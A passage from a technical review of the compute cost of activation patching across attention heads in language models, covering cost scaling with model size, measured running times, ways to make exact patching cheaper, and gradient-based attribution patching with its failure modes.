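For the last row, 5,120 heads times 200 prompts is about 1.02 million passes. Each pass takes $2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 200 = 2.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations, so the full sweep takes about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$. Dividing by the assumed speed gives about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, the sweep costs about $60.

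These times are optimistic. A GPU only gets near the assumed speed when it processes many prompts together, because otherwise it spends much of its time loading weights from memory. The figure for GPT-2 small is unrealistic because starting a pass takes longer than the arithmetic. At 10 milliseconds per pass, that sweep would take about five minutes.

### Why the cost grows faster than the model

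A larger model takes longer to run and also has more heads to test. Developers tend to keep the width of a head fixed, often at 64 or 128 numbers, and add heads as the residual stream gets wider. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this convention to estimate the cost of patching. For a model with $L$ layers and heads of width $w$,

$$N \approx 12Ld^2, \qquad H = \frac{Ld}{w}$$

If depth grows in proportion to width, $N$ grows as $d^3$ and $H$ as $d^2$. Therefore

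$$H \propto N^{2/3}, \qquad C \propto N \times H \propto N^{5/3}$$

for a fixed set of prompts. A model with ten times the parameters costs about 46 times as much to sweep.

Llama-3.1-70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. The rule predicts 4.2 times as many heads and 37 times the compute, but the actual factors are 5 and 44 because depth grew faster than width. The residual stream is twice as wide, while the number of layers rose from 32 to 80. The rule is more accurate for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 heads in total. That is 3.15 times as many as the 70B model has, and the rule predicts 3.2. A full sweep of the 405B model on the same 200 prompts would take about 360 GPU-hours.

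The rule is less reliable between model families, because developers choose different head widths. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the layers and heads of its 12 test models. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, about a quarter as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and half the parameters, so a sweep takes between a seventh and an eighth of the compute.

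Mixture-of-experts models are another exception, because they send each token through only some of their MLP weights. Mixtral-8x7B stores about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, and the smaller number goes in the formula. It has 1,024 heads, as many as Mistral-7B, so a sweep takes roughly twice as much compute as for Mistral-7B, although the model takes up more than six times the memory.

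### Measured running times

Park and colleagues compared the running times of several methods on AG News, the task of sorting news items into four categories. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a single Nvidia A6000, a slower card than the H100. The totals below are in minutes and include choosing the heads and answering the test prompts. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Fixed cost |
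|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 15.7 | 78.3 | 156.7 | 0 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 24.8 | 124.2 | 248.4 | 0 |
| Function vector, heads chosen by patching | 269.8 | 332.7 | 411.2 | 254 |
| Park and colleagues' learned selection | 22.0 | 88.6 | 172.0 | 5 |

For function vectors, going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts adds 141.4 minutes, or 15.7 minutes per thousand. Prompts without examples take just as long, so applying a function vector adds essentially no time once it has been built. Subtracting 15.7 from the total for 1,000 prompts leaves about 254 minutes for choosing the heads and building the vector. The same calculation gives about 5 minutes for the learned selection, which tunes one weight per head by gradient descent.

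Some of that gap probably comes from the code rather than the methods. Park and colleagues used the function-vector settings that the official repository gives for Llama-2-7B. If these included 25 corrupted prompts, as in Todd and colleagues' experiments, the sweep took 25,600 patched passes at about 0.6 seconds each. If a prompt with ten news items has about 500 tokens, the GPU was doing about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, roughly a tenth of its nominal 16-bit speed. At 40% of nominal speed, the sweep would take nearly an hour, which is around ten times as long as the learned selection took, instead of the fifty times shown in the table. Park and colleagues attribute the slowness of another method they tested to an inefficient loop in its original code.

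The up-front time matters less if the experimenter uses the heads often. Compared with putting ten examples in every prompt, function vectors save about nine minutes per thousand prompts, so they make up for the up-front time after about 28,000 prompts, or about 650 with the learned selection. An experimenter who only wants to know which heads matter spends all of the up-front time just to get the list.

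Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They force a head to direct 99% of its attention from one chosen word to another, rather than patching its output, and measure whether translation accuracy improves. They test ten kinds of word relation, such as from a pronoun in the translation to the noun it refers to. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, so a full sweep requires 13,440 evaluations. Each takes 26 minutes on an H100, for a total of 5,824 GPU-hours. Using gradients to preselect the most promising 3% of head-relation pairs reduces this to 175 GPU-hours.

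Most of that GPU time comes from the size of each evaluation, not the number of heads. Each evaluation covers 12,000 examples with an average of three candidate translations, or 36,000 sequences. With a single relation and 200 examples, the same sweep would take about 10 GPU-hours. The large sample is useful because Maka and colleagues measure accuracy, and small changes in accuracy are hard to detect with few examples. An accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 examples and 0.4 with 12,000. The logit difference registers changes too small to flip an answer, so it usually needs fewer prompts.

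### What multiplies the cost

The basic formula covers one patch per head on each prompt, and many experiments need more than that.

Patching each head separately at each token position multiplies the number of forward passes by the length of the prompt. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, so patching one pair of 100-token prompts takes 120,000 passes. Estimating all of these effects with gradients takes about as much computation as four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less.

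Testing queries, keys and values separately from the output takes up to three more sweeps, as in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. Grouped-query attention can reduce the number of passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 256 key heads, and patching each shared key once takes a quarter as many passes as patching it separately for every query head. The result then describes the group of query heads that share the key, rather than one head.

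**Pairs of heads.** Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, so testing every pair for the AND and OR arrangements described earlier takes about 500 times as many passes as testing single heads. Tracing which heads supply information to which others takes even more passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) puts the number of connections in this model at more than 1.5 million. Most of them come from the roughly 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, each of which gives three connections because the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values. Testing every connection on one 200-token prompt would take more than three GPU-hours at the speed assumed above, and 200 prompts would take about four weeks. Since the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of heads, the compute needed grows as about $N^{7/3}$.

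The formula assumes that the metric needs only the scores for the next token. If the metric needs a whole answer, the model must generate it one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched whole layers, attention outputs and MLP outputs on 215 examples, generating up to 4,096 tokens each time. Even with only these three components per layer, this took between a few hours and about a day per model on one A100-class GPU. In a model with 32 heads per layer, testing the heads instead would take roughly ten times as many runs.

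An experimenter who wants a separate list of heads for each task has to repeat the sweep for each one. The same applies to each patching direction, type of corrupted prompt and checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Two directions, three types of corruption and ten checkpoints make 60 sweeps, which would take 27 hours for Llama-3.1-8B at 27 minutes per sweep.

Even with these additions, heads are cheap to test compared with neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, as many as Llama-3.1-70B. At the speed assumed above, exact patching on that one prompt would take:

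| What each pass replaces | Passes | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| One head at all positions | 5,120 | 31 minutes |
| One head at one position | 5.2 million | 22 days |
| One neuron at one position | 2.7 billion | 31 years |

The last row comes to about two thirds of the computation used to train Chinchilla, which took roughly $6N$ operations for each of 1.4 trillion tokens. Averaging over prompts would multiply it further. Neuron sweeps therefore have to be approximated, while head sweeps may not need to be, depending on the experiment.

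### Memory and access

A sweep needs little more memory than running the model normally. In 16-bit numbers, the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up 16 GB and fit on one GPU. The 70B model's weights take up 140 GB and need at least two 80 GB GPUs. The 405B model's weights take up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight such GPUs. A laboratory may therefore be unable to run a sweep on the largest open models even if it can afford the GPU-hours. If the model fits, the sweep is easy to speed up. No patched run depends on another, so ten copies of the model can finish in a tenth of the time.

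The stored activations take little memory. All the head outputs of Llama-3.1-70B at one token take up 1.3 MB. Keeping them for every token of 200 prompts, each 200 tokens long, would take 52 GB, but an experimenter can process one prompt at a time and discard its activations afterwards.

Some settings raise the requirements. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* loads its model in 32-bit precision, which doubles the memory for the model weights compared with 16-bit, and uses an attention implementation that exposes every attention weight. Faster implementations avoid storing the attention weights. They work for patching head outputs, but not for experiments that read or edit attention weights.

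Gradient methods save time but use more memory, because the model has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. Maka and colleagues measured peak memory of 25.7 GB when evaluating EuroLLM 9B on English-to-German pronouns and 58.3 GB when calculating gradients on the same data, even with half the batch size. On another dataset the gradients took 73.7 GB, close to the limit of an 80 GB card. A GPU that can run an exact sweep may therefore be too small for the gradient estimate.

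Activation patching requires reading a head's output and overwriting it in the middle of a run, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't allow. Park and colleagues note that their method, which has the same requirement, cannot run on proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Outside researchers are limited to models with published weights, unless a developer gives them special access.

### When a full sweep is affordable

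Papers that propose faster methods often describe exact patching as prohibitively expensive. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it this way at scale, and Kramár and colleagues say much the same about the largest models. This is plainly true for neurons, and for connections between heads on more than a handful of prompts, but much less true for whole heads. With a few hundred short prompts, one patch per head and a metric that needs only the next token, sweeping a model with up to about 10 billion parameters takes between minutes and a few hours on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about a day of GPU time with efficient code, and perhaps several days without it.

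Published experiments support this. Zhang and Wang used exact patching as the reference for judging their approximations, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their largest test on Llama-3.1-8B used 200 prompts, so patching each of the 1,024 heads took 204,800 patched passes, the same number as in the first table above. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* swept all 1,152 heads of an 8-billion-parameter model several times.

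Todd and colleagues also ran a full sweep on Llama 2 70B in 2023, using 25 corrupted prompts per task, which comes to 128,000 patched passes. If ten pairs of words are about 100 tokens, each task would take a little over an hour on an H100 at the assumed speed. Opiełka and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats used 1,050 prompts, which comes to about 5.4 million patched passes in Llama 3.1 70B.

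Timing a few dozen patched passes on the hardware to be used and multiplying the average time by $HP$ gives a better estimate than the formula. It includes the code's inefficiencies, which may have accounted for most of the running time in Park and colleagues' experiment. If the estimate is a few GPU-hours, approximating the scores saves little time and introduces errors that need checking. If it is several weeks, the number of prompts and token positions is worth reconsidering first, since dataset size added far more compute than model size did in Maka and colleagues' case.

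## Making exact patching cheaper

A sweep repeats a lot of computation that the patches cannot affect, and it uses as many runs on heads with no effect as on heads that matter. Skipping the repeated computation leaves every score the same apart from rounding errors. Using fewer runs on unpromising heads can also save a lot of computation, but some of those heads may be important.

### Running several patches at once

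The simplest change is to put several patched runs into one batch, with a different head patched in each row. The total arithmetic stays the same, but the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once per batch instead of once per run. This helps most with short prompts. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic for a 15-token prompt takes only 0.6 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier, so eight patched copies take about as long as one. With a 200-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 8 milliseconds, so batching saves much less time.

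Memory limits the batch size, and logits often take up most of that memory. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 32-bit logits for every position of a 200-token prompt take up about 100 MB for each prompt in the batch. If the metric uses only the next-token logits, the model can compute logits at the final position alone. Batch size affects rounding, so it should be the same for all heads.

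### Recomputing only what the patch changes

A patch in layer 60 of an 80-layer model has no effect on layers 1 to 59. The experimenter can save the residual stream that enters layer 60 in the unpatched run and start every patched run for that layer from there. If all layers have the same number of heads, the average share of the model that still has to run is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{L-\ell+1}{L}=\frac{L+1}{2L}$$

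which is 50.6% for 80 layers. A sweep that goes through the layers in order needs only one saved residual stream per prompt at a time, so storage isn't a problem.

Patching only at the final token, as in the function-vector procedure, saves much more computation. Heads bring in information only from earlier positions, so a change at the final token leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged in every layer. The experimenter can store these keys and values during the unpatched run, as a model does when it generates text, and then recompute only the final token for each patch.

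Running one token through the whole model takes about $2N$ operations, and restarting from the patched layer halves this to $N$. With one unpatched run over all $T$ tokens, the cost per prompt is

$$2NT + HN = 2NT\left(1+\frac{H}{2T}\right)$$

For 5,120 heads and a 200-token prompt, $H/2T$ is 12.8, so the patches take as much arithmetic as about 13 full passes instead of 5,120.

The running time falls by less, because the GPU still has to read the weights. The table gives the time spent on arithmetic and the time spent reading memory for the sweep of Llama-3.1-70B described earlier, with 200 prompts of 200 tokens. A GPU can do both at once, so the running time is roughly the longer of the two.

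| How the patched runs work | Arithmetic | Reading weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one head at a time | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| Restart from the patched layer | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Restart and recompute only the final token | 3 minutes | 6 hours |
| The same, with a layer's 64 heads in one batch | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| The same, with all heads in one growing batch | 3 minutes | 8 seconds |

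Without batching, the arithmetic falls by a factor of nearly 400, but the sweep becomes only about three times faster, because each run reads, on average, half of the model's weights to process one token. Batching the heads of a layer removes most of these reads. The growing batch in the last row starts with the unpatched final token, adds 64 patched copies at each layer and carries them all through the remaining layers, so the GPU reads the weights only once per prompt.

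All these copies can share the prompt's stored keys and values, which take up 66 MB in this model. Attention code that requires a separate set for each row would need 335 GB for 5,120 rows, so the code must be written to share one set.

This does not work when a patch replaces a head's output at every position, because the residual stream then changes at earlier positions too, which changes the keys and values in later layers. Using the stored ones would block every effect that passes through an earlier position and so give the wrong scores. Restarting from the patched layer still works. If the clean and corrupted prompts begin with the same words, reusing the keys and values for those words also works, because a head's outputs are identical in both runs up to the first token that differs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" leaves nine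 of the 14 tokens reusable. In a sweep that patches each position separately, each patch requires recomputing only the patched position and later ones. On average this is half the positions and half the layers, so the arithmetic falls to about a quarter.

Common software doesn't necessarily include these savings. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), a test report that prints the library's patching code, shows a loop that runs the whole model from the input tokens for every head. The loop can process a batch of prompts, but it patches the same head in all of them and stores one number for the batch, which is enough to rank heads but not to calculate how much a head's effect varies between prompts. AutoCircuit, a library for patching the connections between components, saves some repeated work. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, the post that introduced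 it, one of its algorithms caches layers when it patches connections into later ones.

Someone who writes this code can test it by also scoring a few heads from different layers with ordinary full runs. The two sets of scores should agree to within rounding error. If only the heads in early layers disagree, the code is probably reusing a stored value that the patch should have changed.

### Screening whole layers first

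Another approach is to patch all the heads of a layer together, then test single heads only in layers with a large effect. *HydraHead* does this in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. Its aim is to replace most heads with a form of attention that needs less compute, while keeping the heads the model needs to find information in long texts.

Patching whole layers first takes 28 runs per prompt, and patching the individual heads in each layer that passes this screen takes another 16. If 10 layers pass, the total is 188 runs instead of 448. If 20 pass, it is 348, which is hardly worth the risk. The paper's results suggest that a strict screen would be difficult in this model. Only 29 of the 448 heads were critical for retrieval, but they were scattered, and ten layers contained both a critical head and several that the model didn't need.

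The main risk is that heads with opposite effects cancel out. Suppose one head in a layer raises the metric by 1.5, another lowers it by 1.4, and the rest do nothing. If the effects are additive, patching the whole layer changes the metric by only 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.3, the screen discards the layer, although either head alone would have passed. This can happen in practice, since layer 10 (counting from zero) in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover and a negative name mover.

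If two heads cancel on every prompt, using more prompts doesn't help, but splitting each layer into random halves does. In a layer of 16 heads, a given pair ends up in the same half with a probability of 7/15, so the chance that four independent splits never separate the pair is about 5%. Patching the two halves of each split separately takes eight runs per layer, which saves at most half of the work in a 16-head layer but could save much more in a 64-head layer.

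The screen can also reveal heads that depend on each other. If patching the whole layer has a large effect but patching any one of its heads alone does not, some of them probably form an AND pair (in denoising) or an OR pair (in noising).

### Patching heads in groups

Kramár and colleagues tested three schemes that patch arbitrary sets of components, not just whole layers. All three assume that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. This assumption is more plausible for the logit difference than for probability.

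**Blocks.** This scheme shuffles the components into blocks of a fixed size, patches each block once and then tests the members of each block separately, starting with the block that had the largest effect. Suppose $k$ of $H$ heads matter and each is in a different block of size $B$. Finding them takes

$$\frac{H}{B}+kB$$

runs, and the best block size is $\sqrt{H/k}$, which brings the total to $2\sqrt{Hk}$. With 20 important heads out of 5,120, blocks of 16 need 640 runs, an eighth of a full sweep. With 29 important heads out of 448, as in Qwen3-1.7B, the scheme needs about 228 runs and so saves only half. The experimenter doesn't know $k$ in advance and has to decide when to stop opening blocks. Heads of opposite sign can still cancel within a block.

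The **hierarchical scheme** groups blocks into larger blocks, then searches within those that have large effects. Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. If only one head out of 5,120 had any effect, finding it would take about 24 runs. The saving shrinks as the number of important heads grows, because the search has to follow more branches.

**Subsampling.** Each run patches a random set of heads on a randomly chosen prompt, and every head has the same probability $p$ of being in the set. The estimated effect of a head is the average result of the runs that included it minus the average of the runs that did not:

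$$\hat I_j=\text{mean}(\text{effect}\mid j\text{ in the set})-\text{mean}(\text{effect}\mid j\text{ not in the set})$$

Each run therefore provides some information about every head. Cancellation is much less of a problem, because with $p=0.01$ only 1% of the sets that contain a given head also contain any particular other head. The disadvantage is noise from the other heads in the set. If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then after $m$ runs the standard error for one head is about $\sigma/\sqrt{pm}$. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, 2,000 runs give a standard error of 0.22, which is enough to find heads with an effect of 1. Finding heads with an effect of 0.3 would take about 20,000 runs, which give a standard error of 0.07. That is about 2% of the 1,024,000 runs needed to test 5,120 heads on 200 prompts.

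Interactions between heads bias the estimate. Kramár and colleagues show that if heads interact only in pairs, the bias in a head's estimated effect is $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the other heads. If that sum is −5, the estimate is too low by 0.05 at $p=0.01$ and by 2.5 at $p=0.5$. They tried $p=0.01$ and $p=0.03$ after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

They compared the schemes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each scheme, they counted the runs needed to find the most important components, including a final separate patch to confirm each one. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token as separate components, a finer division than a head sweep uses. The group schemes outperformed exhaustive patching, but gradient estimates did significantly better than both. The next section covers those estimates.

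Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend group schemes mainly for larger components, such as whole layers at many token positions, where they are less confident in gradients. They suggest blocks for a single pair of prompts and subsampling for many pairs, because blocks and hierarchies must repeat their search on every prompt, while subsampling averages over prompts as it goes.

### Using fewer prompts

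The number of prompts needed depends on how much a head's effect varies between them. If the effects of head $j$ on $P$ prompts have a standard deviation of $s_j$, the standard error of its average indirect effect is

$$\text{SE}(\text{AIE}_j)=\frac{s_j}{\sqrt P}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 0.1 for 25 prompts and 0.035 for 200. Cutting the error in half takes four times as many prompts. When the score is an average over a set of tasks $\mathcal T$, with $P_t$ prompts for task $t$, the formula becomes

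$$\text{SE}(\text{AIE}_j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sqrt{\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\frac{s_{jt}^2}{P_t}}$$

This measures the uncertainty for those particular tasks. It doesn't cover how much the score might change with a different selection of tasks.

To decide which of two heads ranks higher, it is better to subtract one head's effect from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Some prompts make all effects larger, and subtraction removes part of this shared variation.

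A few prompts can be enough when the important heads stand out clearly. In *HydraHead*'s retrieval test, ranking all 448 heads with six prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 32 prompts, and the correlation stopped improving after about 12. Prompts can sometimes be shorter too. *HydraHead* selects heads on 4,000-token texts for a model meant to handle much longer ones. The top 32 heads at different lengths overlapped well with those at 16,000 tokens, although their exact order changed. These results come from one small model and a narrow task with a few dominant heads, so a sweep over more varied prompts would probably need a larger set.

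An experimenter can also use many prompts only for heads that might make the final list. Suppose the aim is to find the top 50 of 5,120 heads using 200 prompts:

1. Patch every head on 20 prompts, which takes 102,400 runs.
2. Take the fiftieth-highest score as a provisional cut-off, and drop each head whose score would still be below it after adding three standard errors.
3. Patch the remaining heads on the other 180 prompts. If 500 remain, this takes 90,000 runs.

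The total is 192,400 runs instead of 1,024,000. Some heads pass the first stage partly by luck, so their scores on the first 20 prompts are probably too high. Reporting the average over the 180 new prompts avoids this bias.

Heads that matter only on rare prompts are the most likely to be missed. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest. If the first 20 prompts are drawn at random, there is a 36% chance that the head has no effect on any of them. Its score and standard error are then both zero, so it wrongly appears certain to have no effect. Kramár and colleagues did find a few components that responded only to a particular name in the indirect-object task. Such heads are less likely to be missed if the first 20 prompts are chosen to cover every task, name or sentence type.

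Kramár and colleagues use a more gradual version that works in rounds. In each round, they first take one new prompt and patch every component not yet measured on all the prompts. They then pick the components with the highest average effects so far and measure those on all the remaining prompts. The number picked is the total number of components divided by the number of prompts, so that both steps take about the same number of runs. With 5,120 heads and 200 prompts, each round takes about 10,000 runs and completes the measurements for 26 heads. The experimenter can stop when new rounds no longer produce heads with large effects.

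### Patching paths between heads

Path patching measures how much one head affects the output through another. The experimenter first finds heads that affect the logits directly, then looks for earlier heads that affect those, and so on. Each head found becomes a receiver, and the experimenter tests every earlier head as a possible sender to it. For a circuit of $R$ heads spread evenly through a model with $H$ heads, this takes about $H(1+R/2)$ patches per prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, a circuit of 121 heads would take about 48,000 patches per prompt, compared with 784 for an ordinary sweep.

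To reduce this, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, remove unlikely heads before they start. They adapt FLAP, a method for shrinking models that scores heads by the size of their weights and activations and needs only a few forward passes. Ordinary FLAP tends to discard heads that become active only for a particular task. Their contrastive version scores the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts:

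$$S=|W|\cdot\lVert X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corr}}\rVert_2$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $X$ the activations that the weights multiply. This in turn can discard heads that behave the same way on every prompt but that the task still needs, such as heads that always attend to the previous token. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep every head that either version selects, and run path patching on those.

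They tested this on five tasks in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The first step removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure took 2.45 to 14.87 times less arithmetic than path patching on the full model. The savings can be this large because removing heads reduces both senders and receivers, so keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

The accelerated procedure also missed many heads. On average it found about 64% of those that full path patching had found, ranging from 34% to 88% depending on the model and task. To test each circuit, Andersen and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with those from corrupted prompts. The circuits found by the accelerated procedure preserved 70.4% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76.0% for those found by full path patching.

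The first step can account for most of the missed heads, because path patching cannot recover a head once it has been removed from the candidates. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large, full path patching found 193 heads. The first step kept only 53% of them, and the final circuit included 48%. That circuit preserved 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for full path patching. Some of the speed-up probably also comes from missing heads, since each missed head leaves one fewer receiver to trace.

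A lost head isn't always important, however. For gendered pronouns in GPT-2 large, the accelerated circuit contained about a third of the 73 heads in the full circuit but preserved more of the logit difference (80% versus 74%). The full circuits are also an uncertain standard. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit ranged from 13 to 115 heads, depending on the threshold for including a head.

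This kind of pruning makes less sense for an ordinary sweep, where removing 56% of the heads saves only 56% of the patches. In the four models, the first step kept between 68% and 82% of the path-patching heads on average. Restarting from the patched layer saves nearly as much computation without losing any of these heads.

AutoCircuit speeds up each run when patching direct connections between components. It stores every component's output from the other prompt. When the patched run reaches the receiving component, AutoCircuit adds the sender's stored output minus its current output to the receiver's input. A mask with one number per connection determines which differences to add, so one run can patch any set of connections. Patching all of a head's outgoing connections gives the same result as an ordinary patch of that head.

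This differs from the path patching that Wang, Variengien and colleagues used for the indirect-object task, because their paths from one head to another could also pass through MLPs. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that path patching in general takes much more compute, since the same component may need different inputs on different paths, but that patching direct connections can reproduce some versions of it.

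The post reports that AutoCircuit greatly outperformed the standard code for an algorithm that tests every connection in turn, on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. Part of the gain came from caching layers. Memory is a greater obstacle in large models, because the method stores each head's output at the full width of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-70B, the outputs of all heads for one 200-token prompt would take 17 GB at 16-bit precision, and the method needs one set from each of the two runs.

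## Estimating all heads at once with gradients

The methods described so far all run the model with patches in place, even those that patch many heads in one run. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed while working at the AI company Anthropic, estimates the effect of every patch without making any. It uses the gradient of the metric, the rate at which the metric changes as each number inside the model changes. Researchers had already used much the same formula to decide which parts of a network to prune.

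### Deriving the estimate

Take the corrupted run and let one head's output $a$ vary while the prompt and the weights stay fixed. The metric is then a function $f(a)$. An exact patch moves the output from $a_{\text{corr}}$ to $a_{\text{clean}}$ and measures how much $f$ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $f$ with the straight line that touches it at $a_{\text{corr}}$ (or the flat surface, since $a$ has many components):

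$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx f(a_{\text{corr}}) + \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})$$

Subtracting $f(a_{\text{corr}})$ from both sides gives the estimated indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(\ell,j)=\nabla_{a_{\ell j}}M(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\big(a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{clean}})-a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (1, 3) on the corrupted prompt and (2, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The output changes by (1, −2), so the estimate is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.9.

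This estimates the effect of denoising, where a head's clean output replaces its output in the corrupted run. For noising, the experimenter takes the gradient on the clean run and reverses the subtraction. Both directions use the same two forward passes, so estimating the second adds only one backward pass.

### The algorithm and its cost

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works back from the metric through every layer and produces the gradient at each head's output on the way. These gradients include effects that pass through later layers, so the result is an estimate of the total effect. For all heads at once:

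```
for each pair of prompts:
    run the clean prompt and save z_clean[l, j] for every head
    run the corrupted prompt, save z_corr[l, j], compute the metric M
    run backward from M and save grad[l, j] = dM / dz_corr[l, j]
    for each head (l, j):
        estimate[l, j] = grad[l, j] . (z_clean[l, j] - z_corr[l, j]),
                         summed over the patched positions
average over the pairs and sort the heads
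```

The code uses the short vector $z$, but the full-width output would give the same number. Scoring each token position separately takes no extra computation, and the estimate for a patch at all positions is the sum of these scores.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues adapted this to the function-vector procedure in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), as part of a comparison between attention heads and human brain recordings. For each head and corrupted prompt, they multiplied the gradient of the right answer's probability by the head's mean output on clean prompts minus its output on the corrupted prompt. They also multiplied the probability by a constant before the backward pass and divided it out afterwards, presumably to stop very small gradients from rounding to zero.

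Nanda's figure of four forward passes per pair of prompts counts the backward pass as two. Half of the backward pass normally computes gradients for the weights, which attribution patching doesn't use. Freezing the weights, as Pinier and colleagues did, avoids that work and reduces the total to about three forward passes. For Llama-3.1-70B and 200 pairs of 200-token prompts, this is about 42 seconds of arithmetic at the GPU speed assumed earlier, compared with 20 hours for ordinary patching.

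Attribution patching saves much less arithmetic when the patch is at the final token only. An exact sweep that reuses stored keys and values then takes about as much arithmetic as 15 forward passes per prompt, only five times as much as attribution patching. The main practical advantage of attribution patching in this case is that it needs no special code to share stored values between patched runs.

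### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

With frozen weights, each layer of Llama-3.1-70B has to keep roughly 121,000 numbers per token for the backward pass:

| What the layer keeps | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalization steps | 16,384 |
| Queries, keys and values | 10,240 |
| Combined head outputs | 8,192 |
| Three intermediate vectors in the MLP | 86,016 |

In 16-bit precision, that is 0.24 MB per layer and 19 MB for all 80 layers. A 200-token prompt needs about 3.9 GB in addition to the 140 GB of weights, which just fits on two 80 GB GPUs. A batch of eight prompts needs 31 GB and does not fit. Real code often needs more memory because it keeps some values in 32-bit precision.

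Freezing the model's weights avoids storing their gradients, which would take up another 140 GB. Storing the attention weights adds at least 0.4 GB for a 200-token prompt but 41 GB for a 2,000-token prompt, because the memory they need grows with the square of the prompt length. If memory is short, the experimenter can use gradient checkpointing, which keeps only the residual stream entering each layer (about 0.3 GB for 200 tokens) and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

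### A failure worked by hand

The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the head's output. Suppose instead that the metric is a sigmoid of a single number,

$$f(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

and that the patch moves $a$ from −4 to 2. The true effect is

$$f(2)-f(-4)=0.881-0.018=0.863$$

The slope of a sigmoid is $f(a)(1-f(a))$, which at −4 is 0.018 × 0.982 = 0.0177. The estimate is the slope times the change:

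$$0.0177\times 6=0.106$$

It misses almost 90% of the effect because the curve is nearly flat at −4 and becomes steep only later. When a patch starts on the steep part, the estimate is too large. If $a$ moves from 0 to 6, the estimate is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, although the true effect is 0.498 and a sigmoid can never change by more than 1. Including curvature in the estimate, as Zhang and Wang propose, or taking several smaller steps can reduce such errors.

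Probability has this S shape as a function of the right answer's logit. The logit difference is linear in the final logits, which removes one source of error, although the layers before them are still nonlinear. Accuracy can't be used because it is flat except where the answer flips. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original one, can't be used either, because it is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched run, so every gradient there is zero.

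The approximation's accuracy also depends on the size of the change. Nanda found it decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as a whole residual stream. A single head supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so later layers are more likely to respond almost linearly to a change in its output.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching gives a low score to a component with a large effect. One is the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in a query or key barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole query or key can still redirect the head's attention completely. When only one key changes, its attention weight is exactly a sigmoid of its score, so the hand calculation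 applies directly.

Softmax saturation mainly distorts estimates for queries and keys. A head uses its values and computes its output after its softmax, so saturation in that head does not distort the estimates for either. Saturation in later heads still can, because changing one head's output changes the queries and keys of the heads that read it.

Their solution, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. Kramár and colleagues work with noising, so for queries the steps are:

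1. Run the corrupted prompt and save its queries.
2. Run the clean prompt and save its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys and compute the new attention weights.
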